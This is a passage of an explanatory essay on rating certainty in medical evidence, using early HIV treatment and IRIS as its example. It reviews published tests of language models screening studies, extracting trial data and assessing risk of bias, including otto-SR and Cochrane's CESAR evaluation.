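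The 90% for IRIS has the same defect, because it uses two trials and leaves out the laboratory studies, the cohorts and what doctors know about similar infections. But the objection doesn't rule out probabilities altogether. In its latest full assessment, the IPCC combined the lines of evidence informally and judged that warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C. A doctor also has to decide whether to treat the patient now or later, and either choice implies some estimate of the risk. Climate researchers disagree about whether the panel needs both scales, and the essay mentions a 2017 proposal by Mach and colleagues to drop the confidence scale.

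### Describing the studies without a rating

Studies can disagree because they measured an outcome differently, because they enrolled different patients, or because experts read the same result in different ways. One label covers all of these. A doctor in Kampala and a doctor in Berlin who both read "very low" learn nothing about which disagreement affects their own patients. An answer without a rating could tell them:

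Both trials that counted cases of IRIS found more among patients who started HIV treatment early. The smaller trial, in Botswana, found a striking difference, but its assessors knew who had started early. The larger trial, in Uganda and South Africa, found a smaller difference, and its assessors did not know. Early starters in that trial also died more often. Some specialists attribute those deaths to the immune reaction, while others think the infection itself may have caused them. Cohorts in the United States and Europe showed no significant rise in deaths with early treatment, but their doctors chose when to treat each patient.

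A rating can leave out disagreement about causes, such as the dispute over the deaths. In the larger trial, COAT, 45% of the early starters had died by 26 weeks, against 30% of the late starters. *HIV-Associated Cryptococcal Disease in Resource-Limited Settings* attributes the difference to the immune system, because a follow-up study of the patients' stored spinal fluid and blood found more white cells and other signs of immune activation. *Too much of a good thing*, a case report on IRIS in another disease, describes the cause as unclear.

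Eshun-Wilson and colleagues also found it unclear whether the higher mortality was related to IRIS. Immune activation in the early starters fits the first explanation, but it doesn't prove that the reaction killed them. The cause matters because a doctor would respond differently to an immune reaction than to a failing antifungal treatment. A doctor couldn't learn of this dispute from the grades alone, which were "low" for deaths and "very low" for IRIS.

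An ungraded account can also draw on comparisons with other diseases. *Understanding Pathogenesis and Care Challenges of Immune Reconstitution Inflammatory Syndrome* contrasts cryptococcal IRIS with IRIS in tuberculosis. Early HIV treatment improved survival in people with tuberculosis, except when the infection had reached the membranes around the brain. This suggests that the danger of early treatment depends partly on whether the infection is in the central nervous system. Someone who rated only the two IRIS trials would have no reason to mention this comparison.

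AI developers have their own reason to prefer ungraded accounts. On political and social topics, Anthropic wants Claude by default to give balanced information and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. This is partly because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards one view could make opinion more uniform. A chatbot that attached the same grade to millions of answers might have a similar effect, especially on a contested social policy.

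This argument doesn't justify vague answers. Anthropic also considers it a breach of honesty to give deliberately noncommittal answers to avoid controversy, and calls this "epistemic cowardice". A model that had read the trials and could explain the disagreement would be giving that kind of answer if it said only "Experts disagree about the timing of treatment".

Defenders of grades mainly object that somebody has to decide which studies and experts go into an ungraded account. A model that cited only the article on resource-limited settings would leave the impression that early treatment kills through an immune reaction. If it cited only the case report, the question would look open. Both answers would quote a published source accurately. Cochrane reviewers also choose what to include, but they state their criteria in advance and list what they excluded.

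Readers may also find it hard to compare one ungraded account with another. Suppose someone asks about IRIS and then about the cholera vaccine Shanchol. The second answer would give separate figures for two doses at one, two and five years. An untrained reader could think those figures as unsettled as the ones on IRIS, even though the evidence for them is graded much higher.

A model can give both the rating and the account, and GRADE already requires reviewers to explain why they lower a rating. Supporters of ungraded accounts would still object if readers saw the rating and ignored the explanation. Experiments can test whether readers do this.

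### Leaving the rating to people

Supporters of the third view accept grades but want people to assign them. Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University leads this argument from within GRADE. His group set out the steps of a version called Core GRADE in the *BMJ*, and it is now building an AI instrument to rate evidence from comparisons of two treatments. In *GRADE Meets AI* (2026), Guyatt reports that the work so far has shown how much a reviewer must specify and check. The left column below follows his list, and the right column applies it to IRIS.

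| What the reviewer must settle | What it means for the IRIS question |
|---|---|
| The original question | Whether "early" means within four weeks, as in the Cochrane review, or within one to two weeks, as in COAT |
| The source for the baseline risk | With both trials, 87 per 1,000 late starters and a best estimate of 311 for early starters. With the larger trial alone, 101 and 360 |
| The threshold for rating certainty | Whether the rating concerns any increase at all or only one large enough to matter |
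| The smallest important difference for each outcome, if that is the threshold | How many extra cases per 1,000 would change a patient's decision |
| Whether an estimate is so close to no effect that the claim should become "little or no effect" | Clearly not at a ratio of 3.56, but a ratio of 1.05 would raise the question |
| A fixed-effect or a random-effects model | A ratio of 2.20 (1.06 to 4.55) or of 3.56 (0.51 to 25.02) |
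| How much of the evidence must come from studies at high risk of bias before the rating drops | The Botswana trial carries 30% of the weight in the random-effects model and 7% in the fixed-effect model |
| Subgroups, and which group should show the larger effect | Whether to expect more harm in some patients, and in which ones |

These choices can change the grade. Suppose a program used the fixed-effect model and deducted a level for bias only when flawed trials carried more than half the weight. It would deduct nothing for the Botswana assessors. The interval would be narrower and no longer include 1, so the program might deduct one level for imprecision where the Cochrane team deducted two. After it deducted another level for the subjective diagnosis, the rating would be low instead of very low. The trials' results differ enough to make the random-effects model easier to defend here,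 but a program needs a person or a rule to make that choice.

Guyatt wants the AI to justify every key decision so that someone with a deep understanding of GRADE can check it. He considers the step from evidence to recommendation well beyond current AI because it must account for patients' values, feasibility, cost and equity. This is the opinion of an expert who is building a tool, and he gives no test results to support it. It is still worth taking seriously because his group would gain from a program that needed less supervision.

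The organisations that publish systematic reviews have taken a similar position. Cochrane has formed a joint AI methods group with the Campbell Collaboration, which covers social policy, and with JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. In the group's position statement, Flemyng (2025) warns that commercial interests often drive AI development and that many tools lack proper validation and clear information about their limitations. The group supports RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis), which sets out recommendations for everyone involved in producing reviews, including reviewers, methodologists and AI developers.

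A team from Cochrane, Campbell and an international group on automating reviews started RAISE. According to slides for a meeting of the National Academies in the United States, the team began with an online survey that drew 164 responses, and more than 30 authors from other organisations joined later. James Thomas, one of its leaders, divides the guidance into three documents: one gives recommendations for each role, one covers building and evaluating AI tools, and one covers selecting and using them. Someone choosing a tool should ask, among other things, whether it is validated and appropriate for the task. The National Academies' *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026) records a presentation of updated guidance in April 2026.

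Cochrane explains that the position statement expects reviewers to report their use of AI transparently, take responsibility for it and make sure that it doesn't compromise the rigour of their work. These expectations assume that a reviewer stands between the software and the reader. When a chatbot rates the evidence for a patient, there is no reviewer to take responsibility, and the patient is unlikely to spot a poor choice of threshold. On this view, the answer to the IRIS question would be:

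> A Cochrane team rated the evidence on this question very low in 2018 and was uncertain whether early treatment raises or lowers the risk. Another randomised trial, from China, appeared in 2021. This system does not rate evidence and has not adjusted the team's rating to account for that trial.

Supporters of deference can accept this answer almost unchanged. They disagree with supporters of grading by rule, who reply that waiting for people leaves the patient without a rating until a team finishes a systematic review. Polzak and colleagues cite an average of 67 weeks for such a review.

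They can also argue that many inputs on Guyatt's list could become public defaults. A program could then rerun the analysis with each alternative and report whether the grade changed. For IRIS, it might report "very low" with the Cochrane team's choices and "low" with the fixed-effect model and the looser rule on bias. That would show readers how much the rating depends on judgement. The Cochrane team's uneven deductions for differences between trials suggest that human raters are not perfectly consistent either.

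Defaults would not cover every decision, because no published rule can determine how much extra risk of IRIS a particular patient would accept in return for starting HIV treatment sooner. A chatbot could ask the patient, but it would have to explain the trade-off well enough for the patient to give an informed answer.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement between these views is about facts that researchers can investigate. The case for leaving ratings to people is strongest if models miss relevant studies, misread trial data or overlook flaws that a trained reviewer would catch. If models can find and assess studies about as well as a review team, and can apply GRADE's rules to the results, grading by rule becomes much easier to defend.

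The case for probabilities depends on whether models' estimates are calibrated on research questions where the studies conflict. It also depends on how well grades predict later findings. If "high certainty" conclusions usually hold up in new trials and "very low" ones often don't, a grade already provides some of the information that a probability would.

The case for each view depends partly on how readers use answers. A probability or an ungraded account may serve them better than a grade if they take "low certainty" to mean that a claim is probably false, or stop reading once they see the label. But the case for an ungraded account is much weaker if readers cannot weigh conflicting studies themselves.

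How often an AI can defer to published grades depends on how many usable ones exist in fields such as education and crime. All of these answers also rely on the studies being real. If fabricated trials are common and reviewers seldom detect them, a grade, a probability and a careful description of the evidence could all mislead in the same direction.

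## How accurately models find studies and extract their data

Any grade depends on a table of study results, so a program that grades evidence must first find the studies and copy their numbers correctly. A database search broad enough to catch every relevant study also returns many irrelevant ones. Reviewers have to screen these out, then extract the data needed for the analysis from each remaining study.

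An error at any step can change the final estimate. If the search misses a study, nobody at the later steps will know it exists, whereas a second screener may still restore a study that the first wrongly rejected. In the IRIS review, leaving out the Botswana trial would have changed the risk ratio from 3.56 to 1.91, and leaving out the larger trial would have changed it to 15. Wrongly keeping a study does less harm as long as somebody reads it later, but once it is in the table, it adds results that answer a different question.

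Extraction errors are harder to notice because the table still looks complete. Swapping the two groups of the larger IRIS trial would lower its risk ratio from 1.91 to 0.52 and make early treatment appear to protect patients. Another error is to copy a standard error, which measures how precisely a study estimates an average, in place of a standard deviation, which measures how much patients differ from one another. In a group of 100 patients, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation. A fixed-effect analysis weights each study by one over its squared standard error, so a study with this mistake would get 100 times its correct weight.

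### otto-SR

The boldest published claims come from otto-SR, a workflow built by a team under Christian Cao of the University of Toronto. The team posted *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, Arora and colleagues, 2025) as a preprint in June 2025 and has since revised it. According to the project's web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the papers into structured text, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 screens abstracts and full texts, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high extracts the data. Both companies have since released stronger models.

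The team first tested screening on 32,357 citations from five systematic reviews. A decision counted as correct if it matched what the original reviewers had decided after reading the full texts. otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for graduate-level researchers working in the traditional way, with two people screening.

Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 50 are eligible. At those rates, the results would be roughly:

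| | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible records kept | 48 | 41 |
| Eligible records missed | 2 | 9 |
| Ineligible records kept | 209 | 189 |
| Share of kept records that are eligible | 19% | 18% |

A review team would gladly read 20 more irrelevant papers to gain about seven more eligible studies. But the table also shows that somebody has to read the records otto-SR kept, because four out of five would be ineligible. This would happen even with a specificity near 98%, because the search returned far more ineligible records than eligible ones. A chatbot that calculated a pooled estimate directly from the screened records would be pooling mostly ineligible studies.

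The reference standard is the original reviewers' decisions, which count as correct even when they are wrong. If the reviewers overlooked an eligible study that otto-SR kept, otto-SR is marked wrong. If both overlooked it, the miss isn't counted, so otto-SR's true sensitivity could be lower than 96.7%. The human researchers were scored the same way, so their 81.7% measures agreement with the original reviewers.

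Sensitivity also counts every study equally, while a meta-analysis gives large studies more weight. Suppose there are five small trials of a drug, each with 100 patients per group, and in each of them 10 treated patients and 20 untreated patients die. A sixth trial has 5,000 patients per group and 500 deaths in each. A fixed-effect analysis gives these results:

| Trials that the screening keeps | Sensitivity | Pooled risk ratio (95% interval) |
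|---|---|---|
| All six | 100% | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03) |
| The large trial and one small one | 33% | 0.98 (0.87 to 1.10) |
| The five small ones | 83% | 0.50 (0.36 to 0.69) |

Missing the large trial makes a drug with little or no effect look as if it halves the risk of death, whereas missing four small trials hardly changes the estimate. A random-effects model would give the large trial less weight, but a review with a sensitivity of 83% can still be badly wrong.

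For extraction, the team used 4,495 data points from 495 studies in seven reviews. They did not simply assume that the original reviewers had copied everything correctly. Blinded adjudicators examined the original data first, and the corrected version became the reference standard. otto-SR was accurate for 93.1% of the data points and the human researchers for 79.7%. (Another phase, on risk of bias, is a separate matter.)

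Even at 93.1% accuracy, errors could affect many trials, because calculating one trial's risk ratio takes four numbers: the events and the total in each group. If errors were independent and equally common for every kind of data, otto-SR would get all four right for about 75% of trials, compared with about 40% for the human researchers. Those assumptions are crude, but a single wrong number can distort a trial's result.

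Cao and colleagues then reran the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 citations. otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. It wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review (interquartile range 0 to 0.25), which suggests that it missed none in about nine reviews and at least one in each of the others. In the new meta-analyses, an effect became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one.

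Some of the 50 extra studies may have appeared after the original searches, because the rerun also updated the reviews. But according to the abstract on otto-SR's web page, the original authors probably missed a median of two eligible studies per review. The change in significance in three of the 12 reviews is harder to interpret. A result becomes significant when the upper limit of its confidence interval moves from just above 1 to just below it, but such a small shift changes little that a doctor would care about. Switching from a random-effects to a fixed-effect model also makes the IRIS result significant.

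Two people reviewed every discrepancy in this rerun and verified the screening and extraction before the team ran the meta-analyses. The web page nevertheless claims that language models can "autonomously conduct and update systematic reviews with superhuman performance". The revised abstract claims only "high performance" and describes the checks. Cao's conference abstract of the same title, from May 2026, drops "autonomously" but keeps "superhuman", and reports that the rerun took two days to do what would traditionally take about 12 work-years. The figures support claims about speed and about what models can do with two people checking them, but they don't show that the final estimates would have been right without those people.

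The paper is still a preprint, and no independent team appears to have repeated the tests, which would be hard for outsiders without access to the tool. A librarian writing for UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, could not get access to assess the tool in July 2025, and the page describes it as still unreleased in 2026.

### Other tests of screening

Other researchers have also found high sensitivity, but it varies between reviews. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.5, on 23 Cochrane reviews. They used a balanced set of 800 records to choose the best combinations of model and instructions, then ran those combinations on 119,695 records from repeated searches, where sensitivity ranged from 75.6% to 100%.

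Precision, the share of kept records that are eligible, was 92.7% on the balanced set but between 0.4% and 9.6% on the real search results. At 0.4%, someone would have to read 250 papers to find one eligible study. Precision fell because eligible records were much rarer in the search results, as in the example of 10,000 records, not because the models had become worse at judging abstracts. Precision measured on a balanced set is therefore a poor guide to precision in a real review.

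Sanghera and colleagues also tried ensembles, which combine the decisions of several models or of a model and a person. On the balanced set, 66 ensembles missed no relevant studies. Their best precision fell from 45.8% on that set to 14.5% on the large set, still higher than any selected model achieved alone. The ensembles reduced the screening workload by 38% to 99%.

*Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (June 2026) tests a more cautious approach, in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each classify an abstract and a person decides unless all three agree. Across six datasets, the models agreed on about four in five abstracts, so people would still screen about 2,000 of 10,000 records. When the models agreed, their classifications were more accurate than those of earlier automated methods.

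That accuracy applies only to the abstracts on which the models agreed, which are probably the easier ones. Models trained on much the same text may also agree because they make the same mistake, and then no person would look at the record. The method's stopping rule offers some protection by allowing automatic decisions only when performance reaches a preset threshold.

The same program can look excellent or mediocre depending on the reference standard. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, GPT-4o screened abstracts for a living (continually updated) review of treatments for anhedonia, the loss of pleasure. It kept every study that the reviewers finally included. Of the records that the reviewers had kept at the abstract stage, it kept between 58% and 100%, depending on the batch, and the reviewers later rejected the ones it dropped.

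Results also depend on the model. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* compared three models on abstracts from five reviews. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each kept at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review. Qwen 2.5 saved the most work but kept only 77% to 89% of them.

Tests of newer systems are hard to compare with those of otto-SR because they report different measures. In *ReviewPilot* (October 2026), Xue, Zhou and colleagues describe a system that gives a reason for each screening decision and a source for each extracted value. They tested it with three models on expert reviews in epidemiology, and its best macro F1 for screening was 0.776. F1 combines sensitivity and precision into one score between 0 and 1, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for eligible and ineligible records.

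Xue and colleagues' score of 0.776 could be better or worse than otto-SR's result, depending on how many eligible records their reviews contained. Precision falls when eligible records are rare, which lowers macro F1. In the example of 10,000 records, otto-SR's rates would give a macro F1 of only about 0.65, despite a sensitivity of 96.7%.

### Numbers are harder than text

Extraction results vary even more than screening results. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* (Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts data without human help. The team developed it on 290 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, then tested it on five newer trials of the same therapy. A number counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. For text, such as a country or a drug name, two people judged whether the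 meaning was the same.

| Accuracy on the five newer trials | GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | o3 (April 2025 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 60.4% | 74.2% |
| Text | 68.8% | 81.7% |
| All data | 61.6% | 75.3% |

The later model, o3, did much better, but Kataoka and colleagues still concluded that the system could not replace people for extracting numbers. The model gave an answer for 93.5% of the items it should have extracted, and the right answer for 74.9%. Nearly one item in five had a wrong value, and 6.5% were blank. Wrong values are worse than blanks because a reviewer can see a blank in a table but has to reopen the paper to find a wrong number.

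The same system reached 96.3% with GPT-4o on ten psoriasis trials from an earlier study, extracting the variables in groups of four instead of all at once. On the insomnia trials, this method had been the worst of four methods, with 54.9% accuracy. Its specificity was under 3%, meaning that it almost always filled in a value when there was nothing to extract. The psoriasis set had few missing values, so these errors had little effect on the result. A chatbot reading real papers will often need to recognise that a trial did not report an outcome.

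otto-SR's 93.1% came from o3-mini-high, a smaller relative of the o3 model that scored 75.3% here. The gap therefore probably has more to do with the tests than with the models. Kataoka and colleagues demanded exact numbers, and some of their reference values came from letters to the trials' authors and were nowhere in the papers. No model could have extracted those.

Several other studies also found that models were weakest at extracting the numbers a meta-analysis depends on. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, 81.6% of the cells ChatGPT-4o filled in on the background of 36 studies had no errors, compared with 64.4% of the cells on outcomes. Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own work made little difference to the background data. *AI-driven evidence synthesis* found that Claude made 98 errors in 1,873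 items from randomised trials (about 5%), and 79 of them were in numbers of participants, which are the denominators of every risk ratio. Most of the 98 errors occurred because Claude failed to infer a figure that the paper implied but did not state.

When errors are this concentrated, a reviewer can recheck the participant numbers and leave most of the rest. Errors were less concentrated in a health-economics case study, *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, where AI-assisted extraction was 73% accurate on average and not perfect for any study. Wrong values were most common for costs, at 25%, but overall accuracy was lowest for study characteristics, at 63%.

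Published tests of newer models have been small. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on extracting 48 fields from each of eight studies on repeat knee-ligament surgery in children. Even a perfect score on those 384 fields would be little evidence of how well the models handle drug trials or education research. Newer models probably extract data better than GPT-4o did, given how far o3 improved on it in a year, but how much better is unclear.

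### Whether the tests can be trusted

A test of this kind can overstate a model's accuracy in two ways. The published review may have been in the model's training data, so the model may reproduce the list of included studies from memory, which is a form of leakage. The developers may also have adjusted their instructions until the model did well on the test records. This is overfitting, and the model's score won't carry over to new records. Developers can guard against overfitting by setting aside the test set before they start refining the instructions.

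Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026), examined 229 studies that had appeared by December 2025, covering 440 tests of language models on review tasks. In 99.8% of the tests, all but one, the researchers did not report locking the test set. The studies' average score for transparency, from 0 to 1, was 0.52, but only 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about a protocol. Researchers claimed that a model beat some comparator in 65% of the tests and that it was ready for practical use in 48%, nearly always with qualifications.

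A study can use a safeguard without reporting it, and Lai and colleagues still rated 61% of their assessments of methodological quality as low risk. Their criticism is more credible because Cao, who leads otto-SR, is a co-author.

Leakage could explain more of the results in some tests than in others. Kataoka and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023 and the insomnia review came out in January 2024, so the model could not have memorised its data table. otto-SR's screening test has no such obvious protection if its five reviews were public when the models were trained. Leakage is a weaker explanation for its rerun of the Cochrane reviews, because otto-SR found eligible studies that weren't on the original lists, and a model that had memorised a review would reproduce its list.

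### Cochrane's trial inside live reviews

Cochrane is now running a test that avoids several of these problems. *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol. Review teams will use AI tools while they update real Cochrane reviews, so the finished updates cannot already be in a model's training data. The study compares human-only, partly automated and fully automated methods for abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. The organisers can drop a tool that performs badly and add another without restarting the study.

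Cochrane chose two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 proposals. It considered only tools with public validation studies and excluded those that carry out several tasks with no human oversight. otto-SR reached the shortlist of nine but was not chosen.

*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, a set of slides Gartlehner presented to the National Academies in April 2026, gives thresholds for dropping a tool. A tool fails if its screening sensitivity is below 80% or if the confidence interval for sensitivity lies entirely below 95%. For extraction, the corresponding figures are 90% and 98%, and a tool also fails if more than 3% of its extractions contain major errors, meaning errors that could lead to wrong conclusions. The human researchers in otto-SR's screening test, at 81.7%, would have narrowly met the 80% threshold. On the five insomnia trials, o3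 would have fallen below the 90% threshold for extraction.

The researchers will also trace how errors affect the meta-analyses and the certainty ratings. In *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, Gartlehner calls this the first attempt to measure how AI errors affect a review's conclusions. The results would help show whether a program with 95% sensitivity usually reaches the same grade as a human team, which can't be determined from accuracy figures alone.

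The study covers only 10 to 15 review updates, which the organisers did not select at random, and its analysis is exploratory. It is mostly independent of the tools' developers, but Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of his employers, invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024. No results appear to be out yet, and Cochrane expects them in the latter part of 2026.

The trial does not cover the search for studies. otto-SR's workflow also begins with uploaded citations, so its high sensitivity measures how well it sorts the results of a search that people designed. A chatbot answering a question about IRIS would have to run the search itself. Guidance from February 2026, reproduced by Cochrane, accepts AI search agents for getting a first sense of a literature but advises against them for formal retrieval. If a chatbot's search finds only half of the eligible trials, its estimate will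 be based on only those trials, even if its screening and extraction are perfect.

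## How well models assess risk of bias in a study

After a program has found the trials and copied their numbers, it still has to judge how far to trust each result. In the HIV review, this step lowered the certainty of the evidence on IRIS by one level. Researchers have tested whether language models can make such judgements, mostly with RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool for randomised trials.

### How RoB 2 works

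Sterne, Savović and colleagues (2019) introduced RoB 2 to replace an older tool, RoB 1. An assessor rates one result at a time, so the counts of deaths and of IRIS from the same trial could receive different ratings. The assessor must consider five domains, each covering one way bias can enter a result.

| Domain | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|
| 1. Randomisation process | Whether the sequence was random and hidden from the staff who enrolled patients |
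| 2. Deviations from intended interventions | Whether treatment departed from the plan because of the trial itself, and whether the analysis dealt with that |
| 3. Missing outcome data | Whether patients' results are missing for reasons connected with how they fared |
| 4. Measurement of the outcome | Whether the assessors knew each patient's group and could have let it influence them |
| 5. Selection of the reported result | Whether the researchers chose this result from several after seeing the data |

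None of the domains covers whether the data are genuine.

Each domain has a few signalling questions, which are meant to be reasonably factual. The assessor answers each one "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". Published rules turn the answers into a proposed rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. "Yes" and "probably yes" have the same effect on the rating. The assessor may override the proposed rating but should give reasons.

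Take the first domain, and suppose a trial report contains only this about randomisation:

> We assigned 120 patients to two groups using a computer-generated random list. The groups were similar in age and severity of illness.

The assessor answers three questions:

1. Was the sequence random? Yes, because a computer generated it.
2. Was the sequence concealed until each patient had joined the trial and received an assignment? No information. Staff who could see the next assignment might have steered sicker patients into one group.
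3. Do differences between the groups at the start suggest a problem? No.

The second answer matters most under the rules in Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2019), *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*. If staff could foresee the assignments, the domain is at high risk. If they could not, it is at low risk, or "some concerns" if the sequence wasn't random or the groups look suspiciously different. With no information on concealment, as here, the rating is "some concerns", or high risk if the groups look suspiciously different.

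Another assessor might read in the trial's protocol that a central telephone service issued each assignment. The second answer would then become "yes" and the rating low. A third assessor might know that an experienced trials unit ran the study and answer "probably yes", which also leads to a low rating. Higgins and colleagues allow this kind of inference when a journal's word limit could explain a missing detail.

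The overall rating is normally the worst rating in any domain, though ratings of "some concerns" in several domains can add up to high risk. If the other four domains were at low risk, the assessor with the protocol would therefore rate the result above as low risk overall, while the one who read only the article would rate it as "some concerns".

### Tests against human reviewers

*Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 2 on 100 trials from Cochrane reviews in February 2024. Claude gave the same overall rating as the Cochrane reviewers for 41% of the trials. The weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for neighbouring ratings, was 0.22. The newer Claude 3 Opus did about as well, with 45% agreement and a kappa of 0.19.

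Claude 2 was too lenient. In 18 domain ratings, Claude and the Cochrane reviewers split between low and high risk, and Claude chose low in 16 of them. When the researchers reread the 18 cases, they agreed with the Cochrane reviewers in six and with Claude in none. They would have rated the other 12 "some concerns". A letter by Descamps, Resche‐Rigon and colleagues (2025), *Variability and Advancements in ChatGPT Risk of Bias Assessments*, describes another team's test of ChatGPT-4o on 100 trials, which also found weak agreement and ratings that may have been too optimistic.

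*Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (Rose, Bidonde and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4o's ratings with those of Cochrane reviewers on 75 trials, one from each of 75 reviews. In February 2025, the model matched the reviewers' overall rating for 50.7% of the trials, with a kappa of 0.215. Of the 53 trials the reviewers rated as high risk, it rated 28 as high and 12 as low. The team had planned to include reviews that used either RoB 1 or RoB 2, but all 75 used RoB 1, so the study provides little evidence about how well the model applies RoB 2.

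Part of the disagreement in such tests arises because human reviewers rate the same trials differently. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025) had three trained reviewers rate 46 trials afresh. They used six of the trials to develop instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tested it on the other 40. The new reviewers agreed with Cochrane's published ratings on only 67.5% of trials for the measurement domain and 80% for randomisation.

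Half of the 40 trials were assessed for the effect of being assigned to a treatment, which is what most reviews estimate. For these trials, Claude's overall rating matched Cochrane's 57.5% of the time and the new reviewers' 65% of the time. However, the new reviewers had rated 15 of the 20 trials as "some concerns", so a program that always gave that answer would have matched them 75% of the time.

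The other 20 trials concerned the effect of adhering to the treatment. Claude's overall rating was right 70% of the time, but accuracy rose to 90% when the researchers applied the RoB 2 rules themselves to Claude's answers to the signalling questions. Claude had often answered the questions correctly and then drawn the wrong conclusion, an error that ordinary software can prevent. The 90% is less impressive than it looks, though, because the human reviewers had rated all 20 trials as high risk.

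The two validation studies from 2026 tested models from early 2025. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, July 2026) compared OpenAI's o3 with the study's own panel and with the original reviewers on 50 trials from 50 meta-analyses. Unlike Claude 2, o3 was too strict. It rated 17 trials as high risk, compared with 11 for the panel and six for the original reviewers. o3 and the original reviewers each found five of the panel's 11 high-risk trials, but o3 wrongly flagged 12 others, while the reviewers wrongly flagged one.

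Gandhi and colleagues suspect that o3 was so strict because they had told it to rely on reported information and not to speculate. It marked trials down for not reporting details that the panel could look up in trial registries. A program that did this throughout a review could lower the certainty rating of good evidence.

In September, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) reported that o3-mini-high matched Cochrane's ratings for 74.5% of domains in 29 trials, averaged over two runs, with some concerns and high risk merged into one category. Always answering "low" would have scored 78.6%, because Cochrane had rated 114 of the 145 domains as low risk. The published counts imply a kappa of about 0.32 for the first run and 0.34 for the second, which is close to what the other teams found, although the accuracy figures sound better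 than the earlier ones.

### Improving the instructions automatically

Researchers wrote the instructions in all these tests by hand. *Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2025) used a program called GEPA to write them instead. One model rates example passages, a second examines its mistakes and suggests better instructions, and the program searches for the versions that work best. GEPA used 18 passages for training and 12 for checking in each RoB 1 domain.

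In September and October 2025, the team then tested the instructions on 100 trials from ten meta-analyses. With GPT-5 Nano as the main model and GPT-5 Mini as the second, kappa was 0.60 for how researchers generated the random sequence, but 0.30 for concealment, 0.19 for blinding of outcome assessors and 0.11 for missing data. The optimised instructions helped most where the article usually stated the answer explicitly.

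Li and colleagues also compared GEPA with three sets of handwritten instructions on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GEPA had the highest overall accuracy, with gains of 30% to 40% for sequence generation and selective reporting. The comparison may have disadvantaged the handwritten sets. One was designed for RoB 2, and the other two called for answers such as "probably yes", which the team converted to "unclear" even when the answer leaned towards low risk.

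### Why otto-SR reports 0.98

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports far higher agreement in the otto-SR team's test of risk-of-bias ratings on 345 studies from 12 reviews. Agreement was 0.98 for RoB 2, 0.95 for the Newcastle-Ottawa scale (observational studies) and 0.74 for QUADAS-2 (studies of diagnostic tests). These figures are Gwet's AC2 rather than kappa, and the reference standard and the text the model reads can also affect agreement.

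| Test | Text available to the model | Reference ratings | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | Article, with a shortened protocol or registry entry where one existed | Published Cochrane ratings | Kappa 0.22 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Methods section only | Published Cochrane ratings (RoB 1) | Kappa 0.215 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, effect of assignment | Article | Published Cochrane ratings, or new reviewers who read only the article | 57.5% or 65% |
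| o3 | Article and web access | New panel that also consulted registries | Kappa 0.23, AC2 0.33 |
| o3-mini-high | Article | Published Cochrane ratings | 79% and 86% in two runs, low versus not low |

As with data extraction, blinded adjudicators in the otto-SR study corrected the original reviewers' ratings before these were used as the reference standard. This is reasonable, but it can raise agreement a great deal. Suppose a model differs from the published rating in 30 of 100 cases, and the adjudicators decide that the model was right in 28 of them. Agreement rises from 70% to 98% although the model's answers haven't changed. Adjudication would have raised Claude 2's agreement much less, because the researchers who reread its 18 most serious disagreements never judged it to be right.

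An earlier study, *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2024), tested ChatGPT and Claude on 30 trials and also found high agreement with human ratings made specially for the study. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues give its kappas as 0.54 to 0.96 for ChatGPT and 0.76 to 0.96 for Claude. But the investigators made the ratings themselves, used a modified RoB 1, and calculated agreement on only two categories, low and high.

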